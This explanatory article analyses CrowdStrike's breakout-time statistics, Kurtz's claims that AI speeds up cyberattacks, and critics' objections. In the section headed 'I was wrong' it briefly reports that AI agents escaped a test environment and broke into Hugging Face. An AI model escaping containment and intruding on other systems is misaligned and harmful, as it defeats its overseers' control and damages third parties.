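# George Kurtz on breakout time and the speed of AI-assisted cyberattacks

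## What does breakout time measure, and can the yearly figures be compared?

George Kurtz is a co-founder and the chief executive of CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security software for computers, cloud systems and user accounts and investigates break-ins for its customers. Since 2018 CrowdStrike has published an average for what it calls breakout time, the time between an intruder first gaining access to a network and first moving to another system on it. Kurtz has long cited the average as a sign that attackers are getting faster, but in September 2026 he declared the measure obsolete.

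For criminal groups, the average fell from 62 minutes in 2023 to 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The earlier trend is less clear, because the first figures cover a different set of intruders and the published average rose more than fourfold between 2017 and 2019.

### One intrusion, timed

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's initial access to a network and lateral movement, the spread from the first compromised system to others in the same network. Suppose a clerk opens an email attachment at 9.00, and the program inside gives an intruder control of the clerk's laptop. This is initial access. The intruder checks whose machine it is, what the account may do and which servers it can reach, then looks for wider permissions and for passwords other people have left on the laptop. One password belongs to a technician who once logged in to fix a printer, and at 9.29 the intruder uses it to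 enter the company's file server. This is lateral movement, so the breakout time is 29 minutes. It does not include anything the intruder does on the server afterwards, such as stealing files or locking them for ransom.

Until 9.29 the defenders' job is fairly small: isolate one laptop and lock one account. Afterwards it grows quickly, because an intruder who is also on a second system can come back even if the defenders quarantine the first. Param Singh, who ran CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team OverWatch, gave this explanation in Dark Reading's *Attacker Breakout Time Shrinks Again, Underscoring Need for Automation* (2023). An intruder who reaches the domain controller, the server that governs the accounts on a Windows network, has access to everything.

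Breakout time applies to intrusions carried out by a person at a keyboard. When rival companies objected that ransomware can act in milliseconds, CrowdStrike replied in *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021) that they had confused two problems. It said that software should block a malicious file immediately, without human help, while breakout time concerns an active adversary who moves through a network step by step, often with stolen passwords and no malicious file.

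### Where the measure came from

CrowdStrike (2018) introduced breakout time in that year's *Global Threat Report*, its annual review of intrusions, with an average of 1 hour 58 minutes for 2017. Kurtz presented the figure in a post that CrowdStrike (2018) published the same day, and wrote that such a short window left little room for error. The industry already measured dwell time, which runs from the break-in to its discovery. The two can differ greatly. For 2022, Dark Reading reported a dwell time of 16 days, citing the incident-response firm Mandiant, while CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals was 84 minutes. CrowdStrike objected that dwell time showed how late victims noticed an intruder but not what the intruder had been doing.

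Dmitri Alperovitch, also a co-founder of the company and then its chief technology officer, made the fullest case for the new measure in CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019). He argued that speed is a better proxy for attackers' ability than the sophistication of their malicious software or the number of zero-day exploits they use (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about). Attackers can buy or steal the software and the exploits, he reasoned, but finding a way through an unfamiliar network takes skilled operators. CrowdStrike (2019) therefore ranked attackers by their average breakout time in 2018. Russian state groups were fastest at 18 minutes 49 seconds, followed by North Korean groups at 2 hours 20 minutes, Chinese groups at about 4 hours, Iranian groups at 5 hours 9 minutes, and eCrime, CrowdStrike's word for financially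 motivated intrusion, at 9 hours 42 minutes.

Part of that argument has become less convincing. In SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike threat report* (2021), Singh attributed intruders' much greater speed to a move to bigger targets and to ransomware as a service, in which developers supply ready-made tools to other criminals. He said attackers could now buy these tools, which helped them move very quickly. If attackers can buy speed as well as exploits, a short breakout time no longer distinguishes skilled attackers from others.

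Alperovitch tied the measure to a target for defenders, the 1-10-60 rule, which allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to contain it. The average breakout time in 2017 was nearly two hours, so a team that met the rule would have had almost an hour to spare. In 2019 Alperovitch warned that the rule could be too slow against Russian state groups. By 2025 it could also be too slow against ordinary criminals, since a defender who took the full sixty minutes would finish half an hour after the average breakout.

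Alperovitch added two caveats about the averages. First, they hide considerable variation between intrusions and between groups in the same category; some criminal groups took far less than nine hours. Second, breakout time depends on the victim, so an attacker who keeps choosing networks with "as many holes as Swiss cheese" will look fast. He expected this second problem to fade because the groups that CrowdStrike tracked attacked many industries and regions. Luck does even out over many victims, but a group that prefers weak victims will still look fast however many it attacks.

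### The figures from 2017 to 2025

It helps to distinguish the year of the intrusions from the year of the report. CrowdStrike itself confused the two in its 2021 post, which put the Russian groups' 19 minutes, a 2018 figure, next to the nine-hour average for 2019.

| Year of the intrusions | Year of the report | Intruders covered | Average | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | All | 1 h 58 min | |
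| 2018 | 2019 | All | 4 h 37 min | |
| 2018 | 2019 | eCrime | 9 h 42 min | |
| 2019 | 2020 | All | about 9 h | |
| 2020 | 2021 | All | 4 h 28 min | |
| 2021 | 2022 | eCrime | 1 h 38 min | |
| 2022 | 2023 | eCrime | 1 h 24 min | |
| 2023 | 2024 | eCrime | 62 min | 2 min 7 s |
| 2024 | 2025 | eCrime | 48 min | 51 s |
| 2025 | 2026 | eCrime | 29 min | 27 s |

The most important break in the series comes after 2020, when the average went from covering every kind of intruder to covering only criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021) took the 2020 figure from that year's report. (SearchSecurity gave 4 hours 37 minutes for 2020, apparently by mistake, since that is the 2018 figure.) The criminal-only averages begin with CrowdStrike's *2022 Global Threat Report Infographic* (2022) and include the 84 minutes in CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat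 Report Executive Summary* (2023) and the later figures in CrowdStrike's *2024 Global Threat Report* (2024) and the releases from CrowdStrike (2025) and CrowdStrike (2026). People easily omit this restriction when they repeat the figures. Kell (2025), in *CrowdStrike’s CTO says humans are still critical in battling cyberattacks*, gave the 48 minutes as the average for "an intrusion", with no mention of crime.

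A good part of the apparent fall from four and a half hours to little more than an hour and a half comes from a change in which intruders the average covers. CrowdStrike seems to have made this comparison itself. In September 2021, CrowdStrike (2021) announced an average of 1 hour 32 minutes for the year to June and called it a threefold decrease from 2020. *The Universal Need for Threat Hunting* gives that figure as the average for eCrime, but the 2020 average of 4 hours 28 minutes was for all intruders. A week before the announcement, the company had put the average for all intruders in 2021 so far at two and a half hours. That is 44% lower than in 2020, well short of a threefold decrease.

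The five figures from 2021 to 2025 are the ones to compare with each other because they have the same category and publisher, and each covers a calendar year. The average fell by 14 minutes, then 22, then 14, then 19. The decline is fairly steady in minutes, but the last drop is the largest in percentage terms because a given number of minutes is a larger share of a smaller total.

CrowdStrike described that last step, from 48 minutes to 29, as a 65% increase in speed. Speed is the inverse of time, so the increase is 48 divided by 29, or about 1.65 times the earlier speed. Breakout time itself fell by 40%, or 19 minutes out of 48. A 65% fall would have reduced it to 17 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Breakout Time Falls to Just One Hour* (2024) confused the two measures when it reported an earlier fall, from 84 minutes to 62, as a 35% drop. That was the increase in speed, and the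 time fell by 26%.

### When the mix of intruders changes

Average breakout time can change without any group of attackers getting faster or slower, because each group's share of intrusions can change. In a hypothetical example, one group breaks out in 20 minutes and another in 540. If the slower group accounts for 20% of intrusions, the average is 124 minutes. If its share rises to 50%, the average more than doubles to 280 minutes.

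This is largely how CrowdStrike explained the rise after 2017. Its *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) attributed the increase to nine hours to a dramatic rise in eCrime attacks, which took much longer than those of state groups, and added that the state groups' times showed no major change. The published numbers allow only a rough check, since state groups do not attack equally often and the 2018 ranking left out every intrusion that CrowdStrike could not attribute. The four state categories, weighted equally, averaged about three hours in 2018, against 9 hours 42 minutes for criminals. At those speeds, an overall average of nine hours would require criminals to carry out about 90% of intrusions. Infosecurity Magazine reported a criminal share of 79% for 2020, which would give an average of about 8 hours 17 minutes. The explanation therefore holds up reasonably well if 2019 was similar to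 2020.

CrowdStrike had more than one explanation for the first rise in breakout time, from 2017 to 2018. In SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike report says breakout time for threat actors is increasing* (2019), Jennifer Ayers, who then ran OverWatch, mentioned slower adversaries, better security software at the victims, and delays when one group of attackers hands over to another. She called the increase "a good thing".

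Restricting the series to eCrime removes the largest source of this problem, but a smaller one remains because the category includes both practised extortion gangs and beginners. If the practised gangs carry out a growing share of the intrusions, the average falls even if each gang works no faster than before. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, who is likely to face a quicker intruder either way, but it is important to anyone asking why the average fell and whether AI contributed.

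### Which intrusions enter the average

An intrusion has a recorded breakout time only if the intruder moves laterally and someone detects it. Alperovitch said the 2019 ranking used only intrusions where CrowdStrike had detected lateral movement and could name the attacker's category. The 2021 average was similarly limited to hands-on criminal intrusions for which CrowdStrike could derive a time (IT World Canada, 2022).

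The limit can bias the result. Suppose ten intruders, if left alone, would break out after 10 minutes, 20 minutes and so on up to 100. Their true average is 55 minutes. If defenders remove everyone still on the first machine after 60 minutes, the four slowest never break out and aren't counted, so the average of the other six is 35 minutes. If the defenders cut their limit to 40 minutes, the observed average drops to 25. The attackers have not changed, but the published figure makes them look more than twice as fast as they are.

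This is an inference from how the measure works, and CrowdStrike has not offered it as an explanation of its own figures. Early eviction shortens the average by removing the slow cases, but Ayers thought that good security software also lengthens breakout times by making the intruder's work harder. We would need to know how many intrusions ended before any lateral movement to tell which effect is larger. Neither CrowdStrike's 2026 release nor its companion summary, CrowdStrike (2026), gives that number.

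The two documents also do not give the number of intrusions behind the 29-minute average or specify whether it is a mean or a median. The choice could matter a lot. For example, breakouts after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 95 minutes would have a mean of 29 minutes and a median of 15. CrowdStrike's older data show that real breakout times can also vary widely. In the year to June 2021, the average was 92 minutes, but SearchSecurity reported that 36% of the intruders had moved to another system in under half an hour, about as fast as the average criminal in 2025.

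The starting point for breakout time is also unclear when the first intruder is a broker, who breaks in and then sells the access to someone else. CrowdStrike counted more than 2,500 advertisements for such services in 2022, over twice as many as the year before. If a broker breaks in on Monday, and the buyer logs in on Friday and reaches a second machine ten minutes later, the breakout time is either ten minutes or about four days, depending on whose entry counts as initial access.

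The averages describe intrusions among CrowdStrike's customers, who pay for protection and may well be harder or quicker to defend than other organisations. Singh told SearchSecurity in 2021 that OverWatch watched mostly corporations, so it saw more Chinese economic espionage than Russian political espionage.

The four consecutive falls since 2021, all within one category, are still decent evidence that the breakouts CrowdStrike records now come sooner. It is much harder to say how much of the decline reflects faster attackers.

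The fastest cases add little to that evidence. CrowdStrike's record fell from 2 minutes 7 seconds in 2023 to 51 seconds in 2024 and 27 seconds in 2025, but each record comes from a single intrusion, and the minimum tends to fall as a company observes more intrusions. Suppose that one intrusion in a thousand has always reached breakout in under a minute. A company that times a hundred intrusions has about a 10% chance of seeing one that fast, and a company that times five thousand is almost certain to. A record can also come from an unusually open network, or from an attacker who already has the right password and a prepared script. The 27-second case does show that a breakout can finish before a person has read the first alert.

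### What the measure leaves out

Average breakout time excludes intrusions in which the attacker never moves to a second machine, however quick the theft. An intruder may find everything worth stealing on the first machine, or may log in to a cloud storage account with a stolen password, copy the files and leave.

Such thefts can be very fast. Dark Reading described an organisation that in November 2022 accidentally published the credentials for its most powerful cloud account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within seconds, automated scanners and several attackers were trying to use them. In one 2025 intrusion, according to CrowdStrike's release, data began to leave the victim's systems within four minutes of initial access, so a defender who aimed only to beat the 29-minute average would have been far too late.

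These cases may matter more as attackers turn to accounts and cloud services. CrowdStrike's summary for 2025 gives a 37% increase in intrusions by attackers who deliberately work in the cloud, and puts the abuse of valid accounts at 35% of cloud incidents. Some of those intruders move on to other systems, so they have a breakout time. For the rest, the useful measure is the time from initial access to the first theft, which the yearly average does not record.

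## What has Kurtz argued from the figures?

Kurtz cites the figures to argue that security teams need AI to keep up with attackers. In 2024 he presented AI mainly as a tool for human analysts. By September 2026 he was saying that attackers left defenders no time, and that AI should do the routine work of defence by itself.

### From 2024 to 2025

At the 2024 RSA Conference, an annual security industry meeting in San Francisco, Kurtz cited the fastest breakout of the previous year, 2 minutes 7 seconds. According to ITPro's *CrowdStrike CEO*, he said an intruder had taken just 31 seconds to download a toolkit and start exploring the system. He urged companies to replace the software that collects their security records with newer, AI-driven versions, which CrowdStrike sells. But he said companies would still need people "to fly the planes", and that the only analysts who would lose their jobs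 were those who refused to use AI.

A year later he told theCUBE, a broadcaster of technology interviews, that "security really is a function of time". He correctly gave the latest record as 51 seconds but misremembered the average as having fallen from about 68 minutes to 42. The published averages were 62 and 48 minutes, a fall of 14 minutes rather than 26.

In the same interview he described what he calls the democratisation of destruction, in which AI models help people with little skill find vulnerabilities and create attacks. He also said that the line between state and criminal groups was already blurring before the big push around AI, because states' techniques leaked and criminals copied them. By his account, then, criminals also had a way to improve without AI. He put more weight on AI that August, when *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz on $290 million acquisition of startup Onum* (Garfinkle,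 2025) quoted him saying that generative AI makes scarce expertise widely available and shortens the time defenders have.

In September 2025, at CrowdStrike's annual conference, Fal.Con, Kurtz said that attackers used to take weeks, then days, then hours and minutes, and now took seconds, so "the traditional SOC can't keep up" (SiliconANGLE, *At CrowdStrike Fal.con, CEO George Kurtz says AI can help it become*, 2025). A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's security alerts and responds to them. The times Kurtz listed can't be average breakout times, because the longest average CrowdStrike has published is under ten hours. The latest average at the time was 48 minutes, and only the fastest cases took seconds.

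Kurtz also complained about the volume of alerts in the SOC. He said analysts were overloaded, according to techobserver.in, and in his keynote, covered by VentureBeat, he compared the old kind of SOC to a firefighter. Volume is a separate problem from speed. If an urgent alert sits behind hundreds of trivial ones, software that sorts the queue may be enough, and a person can still decide what to do. But a person may be too slow even with a single alert to read if the intruder needs only 51 seconds. For both problems, Kurtz proposed an autonomous analyst that would work under human control.

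### What he says AI contributes

VentureBeat reported that Kurtz cited the new figures, an average of 29 minutes and a record of 27 seconds, in his keynote at the RSA Conference in spring 2026. He gave his fullest account of AI's role in an interview with CRN during the conference, *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz On Explosive AI Growth Potential For Partners* (2026). Asked how much AI was accelerating attacks, he pointed to the fall in the average from 48 minutes to 29, then described several ways attackers use AI.

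He said some attackers automate their entire chain of tools, while others use AI when they land on a system they don't know well. An AI tool might write them a script for PowerShell, a command language common on Windows machines. This second use can shorten breakout time, because an intruder unfamiliar with Windows could spend many minutes on the first machine looking up commands that a model writes in seconds.

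Kurtz also said that AI was "minting new adversaries with less skill" and that AI agents then made them capable. These newcomers will raise the average breakout time if they are still slower than experienced gangs, but they may lower it if AI makes them as fast as he suggests.

Kurtz never said how much of the 19-minute fall he attributed to AI. But he said attackers were using AI "in all these attacks", which is hard to reconcile with the share he gave in December.

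Kurtz was more reserved about defence than Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer. Kurtz told CRN that autopilot had led to more pilots, and that he expected AI to create work for CrowdStrike's partner security firms. Zaitsev told VentureBeat at the same conference that there was "almost no conceivable way" for defenders to keep up without AI agents of their own.

### The forecast about exploits

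Phillips reports in *CrowdStrike CEO warns AI will trigger explosion of cyber attacks* that in April 2026 Kurtz said attackers took about five days on average to build a working attack on a newly announced vulnerability, and that AI would cut this to five minutes. This forecast is easy to mistake for one about breakout time. The reduction would be 1,440-fold, far larger than any fall in average breakout time.

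The forecast concerns the exploit window, the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and a working attack on it. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw on Monday and someone has a working attack by Saturday. The following Wednesday, an intruder uses it to enter a company's network at 9.00 and reaches a second machine at 9.29. The exploit window was five days and the breakout time was 29 minutes. If AI had produced the attack within five minutes of the announcement, the intruder could have entered on Monday, but the breakout might still have taken 29 minutes. Breakout time can also be measured when an intruder logs in with a stolen password, although such an intrusion has no exploit window.

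Companies also need different defences in the two periods. During the exploit window, a company can install the software maker's fix or block access to the vulnerable system. After a break-in, it needs to contain the attacker, for example by isolating machines and locking accounts. Kurtz drew this distinction in the CRN interview when he contrasted the three days many companies allow for installing fixes with the 29-minute breakout. CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI Is Collapsing the Exploit Window* (2026) also treats the exploit window and breakout time as separate measures.

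The five-minute figure is a prediction, and the times CrowdStrike observed were much longer. According to the company's *Tune In*, Chinese groups in 2025 consistently used newly disclosed exploits within days of disclosure, and in some cases within two days.

### "I was wrong"

Kurtz changed his account in his keynote at Fal.Con in Las Vegas on 1 September 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Kurtz called the incident a "watershed moment in security", according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

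In a speech that CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) quotes at length, Kurtz argued that AI had overturned the usual ranking of attackers. For years, he said, CrowdStrike had pictured attackers as a pyramid, with many unsophisticated activists at the bottom, criminals in the middle and a few capable states at the top. The pyramid existed because the ability to attack was scarce, and only a state had the patience and could pay for the talent and tools. Now that anyone could get the same abilities by prompting an AI model, he said, there were no tiers left, a change he called the rise of the "agent state".

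Kurtz then listed the averages of 62, 48 and 29 minutes that he had cited on similar stages for years. He added the fastest case, 27 seconds, and said that CrowdStrike had called it machine speed. (CRN's transcript mistakenly adds "minutes" in brackets after the 27.) "We were wrong. I was wrong," he said. He now described it as "human speed with better tools" and said that breakout time was over. Attacks now happened at inference speed, he said, which IT Brew explains as the speed at which an AI model processes an input and returns an output. Against such an attacker, Kurtz said, "there is no breakout time". He said CrowdStrike would need a different metric for its next annual report, but he did not yet know which one.

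Kurtz withdrew a label and a measure, but not the numbers or his claims that attackers are speeding up and that defenders need AI. He also did not deny that AI had helped earlier attackers, since the "better tools" could include the AI-written scripts he had described in spring. He now distinguished AI-assisted attacks, in which people use AI for some of the work, from agentic attacks, in which an AI system chooses and carries out successive steps itself.

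If even the 27-second breakout was human speed, then the fall in average breakout time from 62 minutes to 29 reflects people getting faster with better tools, and it can't show that autonomous agents were already determining how fast attacks moved. Kurtz based that claim mainly on the Hugging Face intrusion, and he gave no average for agentic attacks to compare with the 29 minutes.

Taken literally, the statement that there is no breakout time is also an exaggeration. Suppose that reaching a second machine takes twenty actions. A person who spends 90 seconds on each needs half an hour. An agent whose model takes three seconds to choose and issue each command needs a minute, which is still measurable and more than twice the 27-second record. A prepared script could be faster than the agent because it doesn't wait for a model. The agent's advantage is that it can adapt when the network is not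 as expected. Kurtz's point is more plausible as a claim about human defenders, who could hardly investigate and respond within that minute.

Krista Case, an analyst at theCUBE's research arm, called Kurtz's framing a wake-up call but noted that such attacks were not yet happening at scale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026). Her colleague Dave Vellante remembered Kurtz's yearly figures as falling from two minutes to 72 seconds and then to 30 seconds. These are roughly the record times, with one wrong, so even an analyst who follows the company remembered the fastest cases rather than the averages.

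Kurtz's colleagues made related claims at the conference. *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026) quotes Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, as saying of the 27-second case, "I've never seen anything move so fast." *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Adam Meyers, who heads the company's work on adversaries, described an attack in which an AI model drove more than 1,100 commands within minutes. Meyers also said that the traditional 30-day cycle for installing fixes was becoming obsolete, a claim about the exploit window.

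Kurtz went further on automation than he had in 2024. The day after the keynote, in SiliconANGLE's *CEO George Kurtz says the AI control plane is CrowdStrike’s next security* (2026), he said he wanted a SOC in which "the car drives itself", though he said a human might still have to take part when something was really critical.

### Almost half of attacks

In an interview broadcast by the American business channel CNBC on 2 December 2026, Kurtz said the threat environment was probably the worst of his career. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports him as saying that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. He worried less about rogue agents, the subject of his September keynote, than about toolkits that ordinary attackers can direct in plain language. An attacker tells one such toolkit,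 developed in China, which company to break into, and its agents carry out the attack.

"Almost half" is a more specific claim than "all these attacks", but Thoelcke's account has no definition of "AI-assisted". The term could cover both an intruder who asked a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email and one whose AI agents carried out the whole attack. The share also doesn't measure speed. If CrowdStrike can tell which attacks are AI-assisted, it could publish their average breakout time next to the average for the rest. That comparison would be much more relevant to Kurtz's argument.

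### The argument in steps

Kurtz has not set out his case formally, but his statements add up to this argument:

1. Attackers are getting faster.
2. AI is the cause.
3. Human teams cannot respond in time.
4. Defence must therefore run at machine speed, without waiting for a person.
5. Defence at machine speed requires AI agents.

The breakout averages are evidence for step 1, within the limits of what CrowdStrike can observe, but they can't establish step 2 because an average may fall for many reasons.

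Step 3 does not depend on step 2, so someone who doubts that AI explains the trend can still accept that defenders need to act faster. A team that needs an hour to contain an intrusion is too slow for the average criminal, whether the criminal uses an AI model or an old script. The cause matters more for predictions. If AI shortened breakout times, better models should shorten them further, but if ready-made criminal tools and stolen passwords did, the decline might level off.

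Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. A fixed rule that isolates a laptop as soon as a known password-stealing program runs on it also acts at machine speed, without an AI agent. Kurtz also needs the premise that fixed rules are inadequate, either because there are too many ambiguous alerts or because attackers change their methods too quickly. His remarks about overloaded analysts partly support the first reason, and his account of agents that choose their own steps is an argument for the second.

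### What CrowdStrike stands to gain

CrowdStrike publishes the breakout figures and sells the defence that Kurtz recommends. In the quarter to 31 October 2026, its revenue was $1.58 billion, 28% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscription contracts, reached $6.26 billion. The company added $419 million of that during the quarter, 58% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

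Alongside the results, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Zscaler, another large security company, for $43.9 billion in shares. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026) calls it the biggest cybersecurity acquisition on record. Alspach (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal* that the companies expect to start with more than $10 billion in combined annual recurring revenue.

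Kurtz himself links the threat to CrowdStrike's sales. *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era* (Alspach, 2026) reports that he told Wall Street analysts in August 2026 that the business had grown since Anthropic disclosed details of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and that the growth showed up in recurring revenue. ITPro's *'The threat landscape is moving so quickly'* reports that he also called securing companies' use of AI "the largest market opportunity in our history". His admission of error also suited the company. He withdrew the old description because it understated the danger, and he did so on the day CrowdStrike launched SafeMind, a set of AI models for defenders.

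CrowdStrike chooses which figures to publish and how to describe them, and it profits when customers find them alarming, so the claims about AI need support from people who don't sell security products. None of this refutes Kurtz. His company investigates break-ins and sees attacks that few others do, and demand for its products would also rise if the danger were real.

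## Has AI made attackers faster?

Kurtz claims that attackers have become faster, that AI explains the fall in average breakout time up to 2025, and that attacks run by AI agents in 2026 are faster still. Other security companies' data support the claim that attackers got faster, but there is little evidence that AI was the cause. There are striking cases of agentic attacks in 2026, but the descriptions of them don't include breakout times.

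### What other companies measured

Several organisations timed intrusions in 2025, but they measured different intervals. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), from ReliaQuest, a company that sells AI-driven security operations, gives an average time from initial access to lateral movement, the interval CrowdStrike also uses. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Sophos measured how long intruders took to go after Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on a Windows network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports how long the group that broke in took to hand over to a second group, in cases that Mandiant investigated. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* summarises incident-response data on how quickly the fastest quarter of intrusions led to data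 theft.

| Source | What the clock measures | 2025 figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Initial access to another system, eCrime only | 29 min (average) | Down from 48 min in 2024 |
| Feminella and Keyes | Initial access to lateral movement | 34 min (average) | Down from 48 min in 2024 |
| Sophos | Initial access to first attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 h (median) | 70% faster than the year before |
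| Kutscher | Initial access to hand-off to a second group | 22 s (median) | Down from over 8 h in 2022 |
| SecureWorld | Time to data theft, fastest quarter of intrusions | 72 min | Down from 285 min in 2024 |

ReliaQuest's figures are the closest check on CrowdStrike's. The two companies had the same average breakout time for 2024 (ReliaQuest, 2026). ReliaQuest's average then fell by 29%, and CrowdStrike's fell by 40%. ReliaQuest's fastest case took 4 minutes, compared with 27 seconds for CrowdStrike's.

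Early eviction can bias CrowdStrike's average, but it probably had little effect on Sophos' figure of 3.4 hours, because the median intrusion in Sophos' cases went undetected for three days. However, some intrusions that defenders stopped at once may never have become cases.

Mandiant's 22 seconds measures a hand-off from one intruder to another, which need not involve a second machine, so it is not a breakout time. Mandiant also found that the median dwell time, from break-in to discovery, rose from 11 days to 14. This does not contradict the other figures, because spies and North Korean workers hired under false identities try to stay hidden, and their median dwell time was 122 days. Kutscher says criminals are getting quicker while espionage groups work on staying longer, so the speed-up is best established for criminals.

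### CrowdStrike's evidence that AI is the cause

CrowdStrike wrote that the average breakout time fell to 29 minutes "as AI accelerated attacks", and Meyers said in the same release that AI was compressing the time between intent and execution. CrowdStrike's main supporting figure is an 89% rise over 2024 in attacks by what it calls AI-enabled adversaries.

Neither the release nor CrowdStrike's companion summary defines "AI-enabled". The label applies to attackers rather than individual attacks, so a single use of AI might be enough for all of a gang's intrusions to count. It is also unclear whether CrowdStrike followed the same groups through both years. A gang might carry out 100 attacks in 2024 without AI and 100 in 2025 with a little help from it. If CrowdStrike counts whichever groups qualify each year, that gang adds 100 attacks to the 2025 total without attacking more often. CrowdStrike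 says most groups that adopted AI increased their attack volume, so newly counted groups probably don't account for the whole rise. The 89% figure is still an increase in the number of attacks, not their speed.

CrowdStrike's release names three groups as examples:

- Fancy Bear, a group linked to Russia, used malicious software that calls on a language model to survey systems and collect documents.
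- Punk Spider, a criminal group, used AI-generated scripts to collect passwords faster and erase evidence.
- Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, used invented personas to place its people inside companies.

Only Punk Spider belongs in the eCrime average. Its case is relevant because an intruder who collects passwords sooner can usually reach a second machine sooner, but CrowdStrike does not say how many minutes the scripts saved. Famous Chollima's personas help it get hired, which happens before breakout time begins.

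For AI to explain the whole fall in the mean from 48 to 29 minutes, attackers would have had to use it in about 40% of intrusions, even if every AI-assisted intruder broke out instantly. This assumes that intrusions without AI still averaged 48 minutes in 2025, and that AI-assisted ones would have averaged the same without it. If attackers used AI in half of intrusions, those would have had to average 10 minutes. A smaller share would be enough if they used AI mainly in what would otherwise have been their slowest intrusions. Kurtz's figure of almost half is above 40%, but it describes November 2026.

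CrowdStrike has not published separate average breakout times for 2025 intrusions with and without AI. Even that comparison could mislead, because the gangs that adopt AI first may already be the fastest. Timing the same gang against similar victims before and after it adopted AI would be more informative.

### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, a malware analyst known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, agrees that attackers are getting faster but sees little evidence that generative AI has anything to do with it. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his site MalwareTech in September 2026, he says he looked for reliable benchmarks comparing the breakout times of AI-powered and human attacks and found none.

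His first argument is about dates. He reads CrowdStrike's graph for 2021 to 2025 as a steady decline that began before ChatGPT, the first mass-market generative AI product, came out on 30 November 2022. The series gives him only partial support. Just one of its four yearly falls, from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, came before ChatGPT, and it was the smallest in percentage terms:

| Step | Average | Fall |
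|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | 98 to 84 min | 14% |
| 2022 to 2023 | 84 to 62 min | 26% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 62 to 48 min | 23% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 48 to 29 min | 40% |

A single drop is weak evidence of a trend, and CrowdStrike's average for the year to June 2021 was 92 minutes, slightly below its average for all of 2021. These figures are therefore not enough to show that a long decline was already under way.

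The sharp drop in average breakout time in 2025 is consistent with an AI effect but doesn't prove one. Between 2021 and 2024 the average fell by about 21% a year. At that rate it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025, but it was 9 minutes lower. AI tools that became useful to intruders that year could account for the difference, but so could any other change in the year's attacks or victims. It might also be noise, since there are only four yearly changes to compare and no published count of the intrusions used to calculate the averages.

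Hutchins also argues that attackers never needed AI to move this fast. The usual routes from a first foothold to control of a network vary little, he says, and a simple script could follow them. He believes most gangs never wrote one because they were already succeeding without one. Worms have spread without human help for decades, and language models, he adds, are slow by comparison. In 2003, SQL Slammer doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes.

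SQL Slammer shows that machine speed is not new, but it is weaker evidence about breakout time, because a worm repeats one attack on every machine with the same flaw, while the intruders in CrowdStrike's average work through a network by hand. The argument about scripts is more relevant, but it doesn't rule out an effect from AI. If gangs held back from automating because it took effort, a model that writes their scripts removes much of that effort, and Punk Spider did use AI-written scripts. Hutchins would answer that criminals prefer to buy ready-made tools, which he considers cheaper and more effective than anything they could build and maintain with AI. Settling the question would require knowing where the fastest gangs of 2025 got their tools.

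### Faster attacks without AI

Other companies' findings suggest at least two ways breakouts could have become faster without AI. One is that intruders could be starting with stolen accounts that have more privileges. Feminella and Keyes found that intruders had high privileges from the start in 47% of ReliaQuest's incidents, and they say this kind of access drives the speed of attacks. An intruder who logs in as a technician doesn't have to search a clerk's laptop for the technician's password. AI may still contribute indirectly, since a convincing AI-written message could trick the technician into giving up the password. The intruder would then break out sooner without using AI inside the network.

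The other is closer cooperation between criminals. Mandiant's hand-off time fell sharply because the group that breaks in now often installs a second group's tools during the first infection, so the second group can start work immediately. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. Even so, if one intrusion in 25 includes an eight-hour wait between the two groups, the wait adds about 19 minutes to the average across all intrusions. As with access bought from a broker, the wait affects CrowdStrike's figures only if the company starts timing when the first group enters.

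Companies that investigated break-ins in 2025 also saw little sign that AI had transformed them. Sophos' responders found one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in that year's cases, a deepfake video that the victim promptly reported. The thirty tools attackers used most had also hardly changed, with only five differences from the previous year. Sophos concludes that the predicted AI shift "just didn't happen". Mandiant's Kutscher reports more use of AI, writing that attackers used it to speed up parts of their work and describing malware that queries language models while it runs. But he does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

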